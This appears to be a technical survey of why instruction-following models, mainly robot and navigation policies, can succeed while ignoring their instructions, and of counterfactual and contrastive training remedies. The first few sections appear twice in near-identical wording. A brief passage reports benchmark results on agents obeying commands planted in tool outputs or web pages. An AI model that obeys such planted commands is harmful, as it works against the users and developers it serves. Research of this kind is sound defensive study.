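# Making models depend on their instructions: from navigation and robot agents to language models

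## How a model can succeed without reading its instruction

An instruction-following model takes two inputs, an instruction and everything else it can observe, and produces an output that should satisfy the instruction. Engineers often train such models to imitate examples of people following instructions. A model can do this well while learning almost nothing about the instruction, because in many training sets the rest of the input is enough to predict the right output. Researchers first worked on this problem in robots that navigate or handle objects, and similar methods for addressing it now exist for language models.

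Throughout this report, ℓ is the instruction, o is the observation or context (everything else the model receives), and a is the output, which may be a movement or text.

### Four kinds of model

A navigation agent moves through an unmapped building using its camera and an instruction such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a policy p(a | o, ℓ), a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next move given the images so far and the instruction. The best methods now reach the target in more than 85% of trials in idealised simulated buildings that they did not see in training, but this success rate doesn't measure how much the instruction contributed.

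A vision-language-action model usually controls a robot arm. Its developers start with a network pretrained on images and text from the web, then fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations to output motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, the first model of this kind. Its notation includes the instruction in the observation, along with the camera images and readings of the robot's own position. Writing the instruction separately as ℓ gives p(a | o, ℓ), as in navigation.

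An instruction-tuned language model is a text generator trained further on requests paired with good responses. For such a model, ℓ is the request, o is the remaining text (such as a document to summarise) and a is the response. A language-model agent runs a model like this in a loop with software tools. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) describes such agents as calling tools, processing outside content and carrying out tasks for users. An agent's o can therefore include e-mails and web pages, which may contain their own commands.

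### The information bound

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a policy will ignore its instruction if it can predict the action without it. Robot researchers call this failure posterior collapse. For example, a robot might only ever be told to go to a door when a door is in view.

Information theory puts a number on this. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty, in bits, that someone who has seen the situation still has about the instruction. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o) is how much the instruction tells you about the output once you know the situation. It is symmetric, so it is also how much the output tells you about the instruction:

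I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | a, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction cannot be negative. If the scene already determines the instruction, H(ℓ | o) is close to zero, and the instruction can add almost no information.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, turn the bound into a statement about training. Imitation minimises the average of −log p(a | o, ℓ), and the lowest value it can reach is H(a | o, ℓ). An instruction-blind baseline, a model trained with the instruction removed, can at best reach H(a | o). The gap between the two is again the mutual information:

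0 ≤ H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

So if H(ℓ | o) is at most some small ε, a blind model can come within ε of the best possible loss.

Take a scene with a door and a window, and suppose that 95% of the training commands say "go to the door" and the other 5% say "go to the window". Then

H(ℓ | o) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

A model that always goes to the door is right 95% of the time. Reading the command could save it at most 0.29 bits per example, and most of that saving comes from the rare window commands. If the two commands were equally common, the entropy of the command would rise to 1 bit, and the same model in the same room would be right only half the time. A test on the original mix of commands would show 95% success, even though the robot goes to the door every time a user wants the window.

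The same quantities can be computed for a single example. Since p(a, ℓ | o) equals both p(a | o, ℓ) p(ℓ | o) and p(ℓ | a, o) p(a | o), dividing and taking logarithms gives

log p(a | o, ℓ) − log p(a | o) = log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o)

The left side is how much more probable the instruction made the output. The right side is how much better an onlooker could guess the instruction after seeing the output than from the situation alone. Both measure what the instruction contributed. If a model follows both commands perfectly in the 95% room, its log-ratio is about 0.07 bits when it goes to the door on command and 4.3 bits when it goes to the window. Weighted by how often each command occurs, these average to the 0.29 bits above. In general, the average log-ratio is the mutual information.

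An instruction can contribute to a model's output without the model obeying it. A robot that goes to the window whenever it hears "door", and to the door whenever it hears "window", has as high an average log-ratio as an obedient one. The ratio tracks correct behaviour only if something else, usually the demonstrations, ties each instruction to the right output.

### When the scene is enough

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a robot can perform tasks without instructions. They trained a vision-language-action model twice on LIBERO, once normally and once with the instruction hidden. LIBERO is a standard simulated benchmark for robot arms, with four suites of ten tasks each.

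| LIBERO suite | Success with the instruction | Success of the instruction-blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the blind model does about as well as picking one of the ten at random. At the start of a Goal episode, H(ℓ | o) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the tasks are equally common. That uncertainty does not last, because once the arm is most of the way to the drawer, the image shows what the instruction must have been. Xu and colleagues point out that a demonstration has many frames and only one instruction, so most training examples come from moments when the task is already clear from the image.

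The bound depends on how many different commands occur in the same situation. A shortage of different sentences is often given as part of the problem, and *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique. But a large vocabulary would not help if each scene allowed only one task, and Goal is the suite where a model needs its instruction even though it has only ten tasks.

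These experiments show that a shortcut is available, but they don't show whether a normally trained model uses it. I think the literature sometimes conflates the two.

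## How a model can succeed without reading its instruction

An instruction-following model takes two inputs, an instruction and everything else it can observe, and produces an output that should satisfy the instruction. Engineers often train such models to imitate examples of people carrying out instructions. A model can do this well and learn almost nothing about the instruction, because in many training sets the rest of the input is enough to predict the right output. Much of the work on this problem concerns robots that navigate or handle objects, and similar methods now exist for language models.

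Below, ℓ is the instruction, o is the observation or context (everything else the model receives), and a is the output, which may be a movement or text.

### Four kinds of model

A navigation agent moves through a building without a map, using its camera and an instruction such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, describe such an agent as a policy p(a | o, ℓ), a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next move given the images so far and the instruction. With the best methods, agents now reach the target in more than 85% of trials in idealised simulated buildings that are new to them. That figure doesn't measure how much the instruction contributed to their success.

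A vision-language-action model usually controls a robot arm. Its developers take a network pretrained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations to output motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, the first model of this kind. Their notation includes the instruction in the observation, along with the camera images and readings of the robot's own position. Writing the instruction separately as ℓ gives p(a | o, ℓ), as in navigation.

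An instruction-tuned language model is a text generator trained further on requests paired with good responses. For such a model, ℓ is the request, o is the remaining text, such as a document to summarise, and a is the response. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with software tools. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) describes agents that call tools, process outside content and carry out tasks for users. An agent's o can therefore include e-mails and web pages, which may contain their own commands.

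### The information bound

A robot might only ever be told to go to a door when a door is in view. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a policy will ignore its instructions if it can predict the action without them. Robot researchers call this failure posterior collapse.

Information theory puts a number on this. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty, in bits, that someone who has seen the situation still has about the instruction. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o) is how much the instruction tells you about the output once you know the situation. It is symmetric, so it is also how much the output tells you about the instruction:

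I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | a, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction cannot be negative. If the scene already determines the instruction, H(ℓ | o) is close to zero, and the instruction can add almost no information.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, turn the bound into a statement about training. Imitation minimises the average of −log p(a | o, ℓ), and the lowest value it can reach is H(a | o, ℓ). An instruction-blind baseline, which never receives the instruction, can at best reach H(a | o). The gap between the two is again the mutual information:

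0 ≤ H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

So if H(ℓ | o) is at most some small ε, a blind model can come within ε of the best possible loss.

Take a scene with a door and a window, and suppose that 95% of the training commands say "go to the door" and the other 5% say "go to the window". Then

H(ℓ | o) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

If 95% of commands name the door and the rest name the window, a model that always goes to the door is right 95% of the time. Compared with a model that has learned these odds but can't see the command, a model that reads the command lowers the average loss by at most 0.29 bits per example, which is the entropy of the commands. Most of that reduction comes from the rare window commands. If the two commands were equally common, the entropy would rise to 1 bit and always going to the door would be right only half the time, even with the same model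 and room. A test on the original mix of commands would therefore show 95% success for a model that goes to the door every time a user asks for the window.

The same accounting works for a single example. Since p(a, ℓ | o) equals both p(a | o, ℓ) p(ℓ | o) and p(ℓ | a, o) p(a | o), rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log p(a | o, ℓ) − log p(a | o) = log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o)

The left side is how much more probable the instruction made the output. The right side is how much better an onlooker could guess the instruction after seeing the output than from the situation alone. Both sides measure what the instruction contributed. For a model that follows both commands perfectly in the 95% room, the log-ratio is about 0.07 bits on a door command and 4.3 bits on a window command. Weighted by how often each command occurs, these average to the 0.29 bits above. In general, the average log-ratio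 is the mutual information.

An instruction can contribute to a model's output without the model obeying it. A robot that goes to the window whenever it hears "door", and to the door whenever it hears "window", has an average log-ratio as high as an obedient robot's. Something other than the log-ratio, usually the demonstrations, has to tie each instruction to the right output.

### When the scene is enough

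In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a robot can perform without instructions. They trained a vision-language-action model with the instruction hidden and compared it with the ordinary version on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark for robot arms with four suites of ten tasks each.

| LIBERO suite | Success with the instruction | Success of the instruction-blind baseline |
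|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

By their account, each scene in the first three suites goes with a single task, while in Goal ten tasks share one scene. At the start of a Goal episode, H(ℓ | o) is therefore log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the tasks are equally common. The blind model does about as well on Goal as picking one of the ten tasks at random. But once the arm is most of the way to the drawer, anyone looking at the image can tell what the command was. Xu and colleagues point out that a demonstration has many frames and only one instruction, so a large share of training examples may come from moments when the instruction adds nothing to what the image shows.

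The bound on how well a model can do without its instruction depends on how many different commands occur in the same situation. A shortage of different sentences is often given as one reason models ignore their instructions, and *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique. But Goal has only ten commands, and it is the suite where a model cannot succeed without them. A large vocabulary would not help if each scene allowed only one task.

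These results show that a shortcut is available, but not that a normally trained model takes it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut makes the learned policy vision-only, but the inequality doesn't prove this. A model can still gain a little from reading the instruction, and when the scene and the command carry the same information, it may rely on either. One of the LangForce experiments also suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce a vision-only policy. On two real-world robot datasets, the blind model reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, though the blind model's is more than 50% higher. In an unfamiliar simulator, the blind model almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model averaged 55.2% success, so the ordinary model had evidently learned something from its instructions that the blind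 one lacked.

Researchers test whether a trained model uses its instruction by changing or removing it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the policy OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction and found its success rate on the Object suite largely unchanged. When they changed the target object, asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero across the models they tested, and the robots still tended to go for the original object. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every command with a generic one such as "do something". One policy still succeeded in 96.2% of trials on the Object suite, but in 5.4% on the Goal suite.

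A blank or generic command is an imperfect test, since the model may fall back on a habit only because the text is unlike anything in its training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, instead gave each policy the instruction for a different task in the same suite, scored it on the original task, and computed the share of its success that disappeared. This share is an upper limit on how much the policy's success depended on the instruction, because a fluent wrong command can also mislead the robot. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 2% on the Object suite and 100% on Goal. For base OpenVLA, an earlier policy with the same backbone and training data, it was at least 97% on every suite, including those where the scene alone would have been enough to succeed. OpenVLA-OFT also receives input from a wrist camera and a reading of the arm's position, which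 may or may not explain the difference. Some robot policies do ignore language on some tasks, but low entropy in the data is not enough to predict which policies will do so.

### Sensitivity, invariance and priority

People who say that a model follows instructions may be referring to any of three properties. Instruction sensitivity means that the output changes as it should when the meaning of the instruction changes and everything else stays fixed. Paraphrase invariance means that the output stays the same when only the wording changes. Priority concerns which instruction the model follows when two conflict.

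Rewording an instruction has no effect on a model that ignores it completely. Fei and colleagues found that rewording commands hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance surprisingly little. Their tests with blank instructions and swapped targets suggested that the model was ignoring the commands rather than understanding them.

A model can also be sensitive to its instruction without being invariant to paraphrase. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, Li and colleagues found that base OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the exact sentence from its training. Its success rate fell to 2.4% with another task's sentence, which shows that it depended on the instruction, but it also fell to 47.6% with a paraphrase. One of the researchers later judged that about a third of the paraphrases had changed the task, but the losses on the rest were similar. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization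 in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a milder case. The policy π0.5 fell from 93.0% to 73.6% under paraphrase, and a modified version that scored 75.6% on paraphrases fell to 2.9% when its main language input named a different task.

The two groups disagree about the fix. Yin and Zhang blame the architecture. In a smaller policy, they replaced the internal features of a paraphrase with those of the original command just before the last stage of action generation. Success rose from 60% to 96%, so the rest of the network could evidently still do the task. Li and colleagues trained base OpenVLA on paraphrased commands. Success on paraphrases rose to 83.6%, against 50.8% for a control with the same amount of extra training on the original sentences, and success under a wrong instruction stayed at 2.8%. At least on this suite, then, new data is enough to make a model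 handle paraphrases without making it less sensitive to what the instruction means.

Deciding which instruction takes priority is a separate ability from following one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how far the system's designer trusts its source. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher privilege. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. Given one demand at a time, every model complied in at least 94% of trials. When the developer's system message made one demand and the user made the other, the models followed the system message in between 10% and 96% of trials. Even the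 lowest-scoring model could carry out either instruction, but it usually chose the wrong one.

For agents, the conflicting command may come from a tool's output. McCauley and colleagues found that, across 32 model configurations, models followed the higher-priority instruction 84.6% of the time on average when the user contradicted the system message, and 69.6% when the contradiction came through a tool. Methods that make a model more responsive to commands in general do not obviously help with this, and could make it more likely to follow a command planted in a web page.

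### Where a remedy can act

A remedy can change the data, the training objective or the run-time prediction. Forced conditioning means changing any of these so that a model does worse if it ignores the instruction.

Changing the data can increase H(ℓ | o) itself. In the room with the door and the window, making the two commands equally common increases the loss penalty for ignoring them from 0.29 bits to 1 bit per example. Glossop and colleagues increase it for existing robot recordings by generating several instructions for the same observation, each with its own action.

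A new objective keeps the data unchanged and rewards outputs that depend on the instruction. LangForce adds a term based on the log-ratio to the ordinary imitation loss. This can give the 0.29 bits more weight in training, but it cannot raise them to 1 bit, because the bound holds for any objective. Lian and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental long-term solution, and offer their objective partly as a way to use existing data that would be expensive to collect again.

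Once a model is trained, we can still change how we choose among its outputs. Suppose that, given the command "go to the window", a model assigns the window a probability of 40% and the door 60%, while without a command it assigns them 5% and 95%. The door is still more likely, but the command made the window eight times as probable and the door less probable. A rule that picks the output with the largest ratio of probability with the command to probability without it would choose the window. Guidance methods build on this comparison, and Li and colleagues mention a robot method, MG-Select, that scores sampled actions against a prediction made with part of the input masked. The comparison helps only if the model has learned something from its instructions. If its predictions are the same with and without the command, every ratio is 1 and the rule cannot distinguish between outputs.

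## Counterfactual and contrastive training in navigation research

Most early navigation work used Room-to-Room, a benchmark made from panoramic photographs of 90 buildings. People wrote three instructions for each of its 7,189 paths. An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. Researchers train agents in 61 of the buildings, then test them on new paths, both in those buildings and in ones the agents have never entered.

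### Removing one input at a time

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained versions of the benchmark's original agent with the instruction, the images or both replaced by zeros. The version trained without instructions is an instruction-blind baseline. Every version still received its own previous action and the possible moves as input.

| Agent | Success in familiar buildings | Success in new buildings |
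|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| No instruction | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| No images | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Random direction, then up to five steps forward | 15.9% | 16.3% |

In familiar buildings, the instruction-blind agent succeeded about four fifths as often as the full agent. The gap in new buildings is harder to interpret because neither agent showed much skill there. The blind agent did worse than the random walker, and the full agent beat the random walker by only 5.5 points.

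These agents learned by student forcing, in which an agent makes moves sampled from its own predictions and learns which move would have put it back on the shortest path to the goal. Under teacher forcing, the trainer moves the agent along the correct path whatever it predicts. With this method, the full agent reached 19.6% in new buildings and the blind one 16.6%, while the agent without images did better than the full agent, at 22.1%. On the same data, the instruction therefore added 3 points under teacher forcing and 8.5 under student forcing. Thomason and colleagues attribute the blind agents' success partly to regularities in the paths themselves. For example, an agent can learn not to turn left straight after turning right.

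They also tested agents in simulated kitchens, where each command told the agent to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. In familiar kitchens, the full agent succeeded 77.7% of the time and the blind one 35.6%, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the targets. As in LIBERO's Goal suite, several commands were possible in the same room, and the instruction mattered much more.

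### Adversarial path sampling

The first widely used remedy was more data. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2018) introduced a speaker, a model that takes a path and writes an instruction for it. With a speaker, researchers can sample any number of new paths through the training buildings and label them without paying annotators. But Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler*, found that one navigator stopped improving after training on about 60% of the randomly sampled paths. They trained a second network to choose paths that were difficult for the navigator.

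The sampler walks through a building, choosing each move from the images and its own history. The researchers replace its route with the shortest path between the same two points, because all the paths in the original data are shortest paths. The speaker, which stays fixed, writes an instruction. The navigator then trains on the new pair, and the sampler learns from how badly the navigator did. If a is the whole path and ℓₐ is the speaker's instruction for it, the objective is

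min_θ max_φ E[L_θ(a, ℓₐ)], with a drawn from the sampler q_φ

where L_θ is the navigator's imitation loss. The navigator adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the loss and the sampler adjusts φ to increase it. Since the sampler's moves are discrete choices, it learns by policy gradient, which makes moves more likely if they led to a path with an above-average loss. At the end, the navigator trains on all the pairs collected along the way, and then on the human instructions.

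Fu and colleagues tried this with three navigators, using 17,000 extra paths each for the random and adversarial versions. Success rates in new buildings were as follows:

| Navigator | No extra paths | Random paths | Adversarial paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.9% | 36.1% | 38.8% |
| RCM | 35.0% | 45.6% | 47.7% |

For the two stronger navigators, most of the improvement came from having extra paths, whether adversarial or random. On a separate test set, the adversarial paths were better than random ones by only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

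Fu and colleagues call these pairs counterfactual because they describe what the agent could have done instead. An agent told to turn right might also consider what it would have met on the left, and what instruction would have sent it there. Each new path comes with a new instruction and need not start where an existing path does. These pairs differ from the counterfactual instructions in the example of the room with the door and the window, where the command changes but the situation doesn't. When several sampled paths leave the same spot, they increase H(ℓ | o) there, but the objective doesn't require this. Glossop and colleagues later built such alternatives deliberately for robots, in CAST.

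Favouring high-loss paths puts some indirect pressure on the navigator to use the instruction, because a navigator that acts from habit will have high loss on paths that depart from the habit. But the loss is also high when the speaker has described a path badly, which happens often. In a later trial, reported in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), people reached the goal 75.1% of the time with human instructions and 42.3% with instructions from the 2018 speaker. The sampler may well collect some of the worst descriptions, and a navigator can do better on those by relying on the instruction less. Fu and colleagues measured success, distance from the goal and path efficiency, none of which would show whether this happened.

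Converting every route to a shortest path also preserves the regularities that helped the blind agents. *Take the Scenic Route* (2020) weakened those regularities by training on random walks, with instructions written by a speaker model. This gave the best results in new buildings, though training on shortest paths was still best in familiar ones.

More training data doesn't necessarily make a model use more of its instruction, even when researchers design the data for that purpose. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, studied VLN-BERT, which picks the best match for an instruction from up to 30 complete candidate paths. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the instructions left its success rate at 56%, while hiding the nouns reduced it to 44%. The model used the instruction mostly as a list of things to look for along the path. The researchers then added 6,000 generated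 instructions with many directions and few objects, such as "Turn right, and walk one meter". The retrained model scored 54.5% with correct instructions and 54.0% with left and right swapped.

### Contrasting paths with paths and instructions with instructions

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, changed the objective instead. They argued that navigators learn only from correct examples and so learn nothing from how right and wrong ones differ. They added three contrastive losses to the usual imitation and reinforcement learning. Each loss pulls the model's internal representation of one example, the anchor, towards those of positive examples and away from those of negative ones.

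Two of the losses are coarse, comparing whole paths or whole instructions. For paths, the positives are other routes between the same endpoints with at most 1.2 times as many steps as the shortest, and the negatives include routes with at least 1.4 times as many. If the shortest path has five steps, a six-step route is a positive and a seven-step route is a negative. For instructions, the positives are paraphrases, and the negatives include versions with the steps shuffled or repeated. The fine loss compares steps within one instruction, treating neighbouring steps as positives and distant ones as negatives. All three losses also use unrelated examples from earlier batches as negatives.

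Most unrelated examples are easy to tell apart and soon teach the model nothing, a difficulty that also arises in contrastive training of language models. Liang and colleagues handle it by filtering and weighting. Let s⁺ be the cosine similarity between the anchor and a positive, and s⁻ its similarity to a negative. The loss is

L = log[1 + Σ exp(γ[s⁻ + m]₊ (s⁻ − m)) · Σ exp(−γ[1 + m − s⁺]₊ (s⁺ − 1 + m))]

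where the first sum runs over negatives and the second over positives, γ is a scale factor, the margin m is 0.25, and [x]₊ is x or zero, whichever is larger. The terms in square brackets with the plus sign are weights. A negative with a similarity of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.35, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses. Before this, a filter removes negatives that are much less similar to the anchor than its least similar positive. It also removes any negative with a similarity above 0.75, on the assumption that it is really a positive. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated examples from a memory bank, but it could be costly for instructions that differ in one decisive word, since an encoder may well place those closer together than 0.75.

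The gains were modest. Success on the Room-to-Room test set rose from 63% to 64% with the strongest of three base agents, and from 57% to 61% and from 51% to 54% with the other two. In a separate comparison without speaker-written data, the base agent scored 57.2% in new buildings. The path loss alone raised this to 60.9%, the instruction loss alone to 61.0%, the fine loss alone to 58.2%, and all three together to 62.1%. Without the filter, the path loss raised it only to 58.5%.

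A loss that compares only paths helped as much as one that compares only instructions, so it is hard to credit the improvement to better use of language. None of the three losses pairs an instruction with a path that doesn't follow it and labels the pair as wrong. They teach the encoder that paraphrases are alike and that the order of steps matters, but a policy could do well on all three losses and still choose its moves from the images. The path loss also treats some detours as equivalent to the described route, though they may pass different landmarks.

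Liang and colleagues didn't test the agent with altered instructions. Their closest test used R4R, a benchmark that joins Room-to-Room paths end to end, and also scored how closely the agent kept to the described route. In new buildings, the agent's success rate rose from 41.2% to 44.4%, but it didn't follow the route much more closely. One measure of adherence stayed at 39.6 and another rose from 36.8 to 37.4.

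### Swapping directions, entities and phrases

Zhao and colleagues trained a compatibility model to judge the quality of instructions written by speaker models. It scores how well an instruction matches a path. The model doesn't navigate, but it is the only one of the three methods whose training data include the right path with a wrong instruction, labelled as a mismatch.

The researchers altered instructions in three ways. A direction swap replaces words such as "left" or "inside" with alternatives. An entity swap exchanges two things the instruction mentions, so "exit the bedroom, turn right, then enter the bathroom" becomes "exit the bathroom, turn right, then enter the bedroom". A phrase swap removes, repeats or reorders steps. They also kept the instruction and altered the path, by reversing it, replacing part of it with a random walk, or moving one point to a neighbouring position.

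The model encodes the instruction and the path separately, and its score S is the cosine similarity between the two results. For a batch of N pairs, Sᵢⱼ is the score of instruction i with path j. Each matched pair contributes

−log(exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ)) − log(exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ/τ))

to a contrastive loss, where τ is a learned scale. The first term asks the model to pick the right path for an instruction, and the second to pick the right instruction for a path. A classification loss is added for the altered pairs, which the model must label as mismatched. This second loss is where ignoring the instruction becomes expensive. Suppose that a path appears equally often with its true instruction and with a swapped one. A scorer that looks only at the path must give both the same score, so it can do no better than a coin toss, and it loses a full bit per example.

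The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen good pair above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 50%. The first column of results below covers real instructions, written by people or by speaker models. A speaker model's instruction counted as good if at least two out of three people reached the goal by following it. The other columns cover artificial alterations.

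| Altered pairs in training | Real instructions | Direction swaps | Entity swaps | Moved points on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 65.3% |
| Direction swaps only | 68.9% | 89.0% | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| All instruction changes | 70.4% | 85.1% | 88.6% | 64.9% |
| All path changes | 69.4% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 92.4% |
| All changes of both kinds | 73.7% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 89.1% |

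Training on altered paths barely helped the model notice altered instructions, and vice versa. Even among altered instructions, training on changed directions did little to help it notice changed entities. The model seems to learn the specific contrast in its negative examples rather than how to check instructions against paths in general.

Skill at spotting artificial errors also transferred poorly to real ones. With the classification loss alone, the model detected direction swaps with an AUC of 89.8%, but its AUC on real instructions was only 59.2%. Adding the contrastive loss raised the AUC on real instructions to 68.3% and lowered it on direction swaps to 83.9%. Although the unrelated pairs in each batch are easy, the model evidently learned something from them that it did not learn from the hard negatives.

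Part of the trouble may be that swapped instructions aren't always wrong. People given Zhao and colleagues' altered instructions still reached the goal 58.9% of the time after direction swaps, 51.3% after entity swaps and 62.6% after phrase swaps. They could often work out what the writer must have meant. A navigator that succeeds despite a swap may be doing the same. Some drop in success is therefore a better sign that a navigator reads its instructions than no drop, but a drop to zero would not be ideal.

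The researchers also used the compatibility model to rank 170,000 speaker-written pairs. Navigators trained on the highest-ranked pairs did better than those trained on random selections of the same size. The researchers again reported only how well the navigators reached the goal and kept to the path. They measured sensitivity to swaps only in the compatibility model.

Later work made altered paths harder to detect. Song, Gianni and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization*, searched for the frames of a path whose replacement would most confuse a path-ranking model, then trained the model to reject the altered path. Success in new buildings rose from 66.7% to 67.7%. In smaller trials, the original method scored 51.4%, choosing frames at random scored 50.1%, and the best version of the search scored 56.5%. However, the replacement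 frames came from a different room, so a model might detect that the path is incoherent without using the instruction. Training would then no longer penalize the model for ignoring the instruction.

Training on altered paths can still have some effect on how a model uses its instructions. Hahn and colleagues trained VLN-BERT to reject paths in shuffled order and gave it extra practice at filling in missing spatial words. Its success rate rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. Swapping "left" and "right" in the instructions, which had not lowered success before, now lowered it by 3.2 points, still a small drop given that the swap reverses every turn.

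### Changing the instruction and recording the response

By 2023, researchers had begun to measure directly how navigators used different parts of an instruction, and the results depended heavily on the kind of model. VLN-BERT was insensitive to swapped turns, but Hahn and colleagues found that they lowered the score of a related step-by-step agent from 62.8% to 46.7%. A ranking model such as VLN-BERT sees each candidate path in full and can check it for the objects mentioned, while a step-by-step agent has to choose a direction before most of those objects come into view.

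Success over a whole episode doesn't show how well an agent makes each decision, because one wrong turn can spoil everything after it. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) tested single decisions in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*. They cut human-written instructions and their paths short, moved the agent along the shortened path, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next move. They then repeated the run with a short command added to the end of the instructions, such as "turn left and go forward" or "walk towards the chair". The path and images were identical, so any difference came from the added command. They kept only cases where the correct move was available along with wrong ones, so they could tell whether the agent obeyed the command or merely reacted to it.

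They mainly tested HAMT, then close to the best available agent. A command to turn left raised the probability of moving left by 0.38, and a command to turn right raised the probability of moving right by 0.44. A command to approach an object raised the probability of moving within 15 degrees of the object's direction by only 0.07. HAMT's errors on object commands resembled those of a simple rule that favours going forward, and forward moves dominate the training paths. Commands to enter a neighbouring room also had a weak effect.

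The researchers compared HAMT with EnvDrop, an older agent with a lower overall success rate. After turn commands, the average probability on correct moves was 43.7% for HAMT and 27.1% for EnvDrop. After object commands, it was 12.0% and 11.1%. HAMT was much better than EnvDrop at following turn commands but hardly better at following object commands, a difference that the overall success rate could not have shown.

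Hiding words has given less consistent results. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) found that hiding object words reduced success more than hiding random words for indoor agents, but less for outdoor agents. It also reported that an outdoor agent almost never finished its task when direction words were hidden. But *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) hid direction words during both training and testing, and the agent still performed well, apparently by inferring directions from the surrounding text. Hiding words only at test time shows which words a trained agent depends on, but not whether it could have learned to navigate without them.

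Current agents build on large vision-language models, and they do respond to their instructions. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, deleted groups of words from the instructions of four such agents and measured how far their predicted movements changed. NaVILA's predictions stayed the same in only 3% of the samples, compared with 48% for AwareVLN. Yet NaVILA has the lower success rate on the standard benchmark, about 54% compared with 65%. AwareVLN can apparently fill in a missing phrase from the rest of the instruction. NaVILA was also the least likely of the four to react most strongly to the words that people had marked as relevant to the next move. Across all four agents, there was no apparent correlation between sensitivity to the deletions and success.

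## Counterfactual labels for robot policies built on language models

Zhao and colleagues could pair a path with a wrong instruction, but they had no correct path for that instruction. That is enough to train a scoring model, but training a robot policy also requires actions that carry out the altered instruction. CAST (Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories) supplies these actions. Glossop and colleagues designed it to work with existing recordings, so no robot has to return to the same place to record the alternatives.

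### Posterior collapse

Glossop and colleagues borrow the term posterior collapse from research on variational autoencoders. In a variational autoencoder for text, an encoder compresses a sentence into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the code one word at a time. A strong decoder can predict most words from the words before them, so it learns to ignore the code. The posterior, which is the encoder's distribution over codes for a given sentence, then becomes the same for every sentence. In a robot policy, the instruction corresponds to the code and the camera image corresponds to the earlier words.

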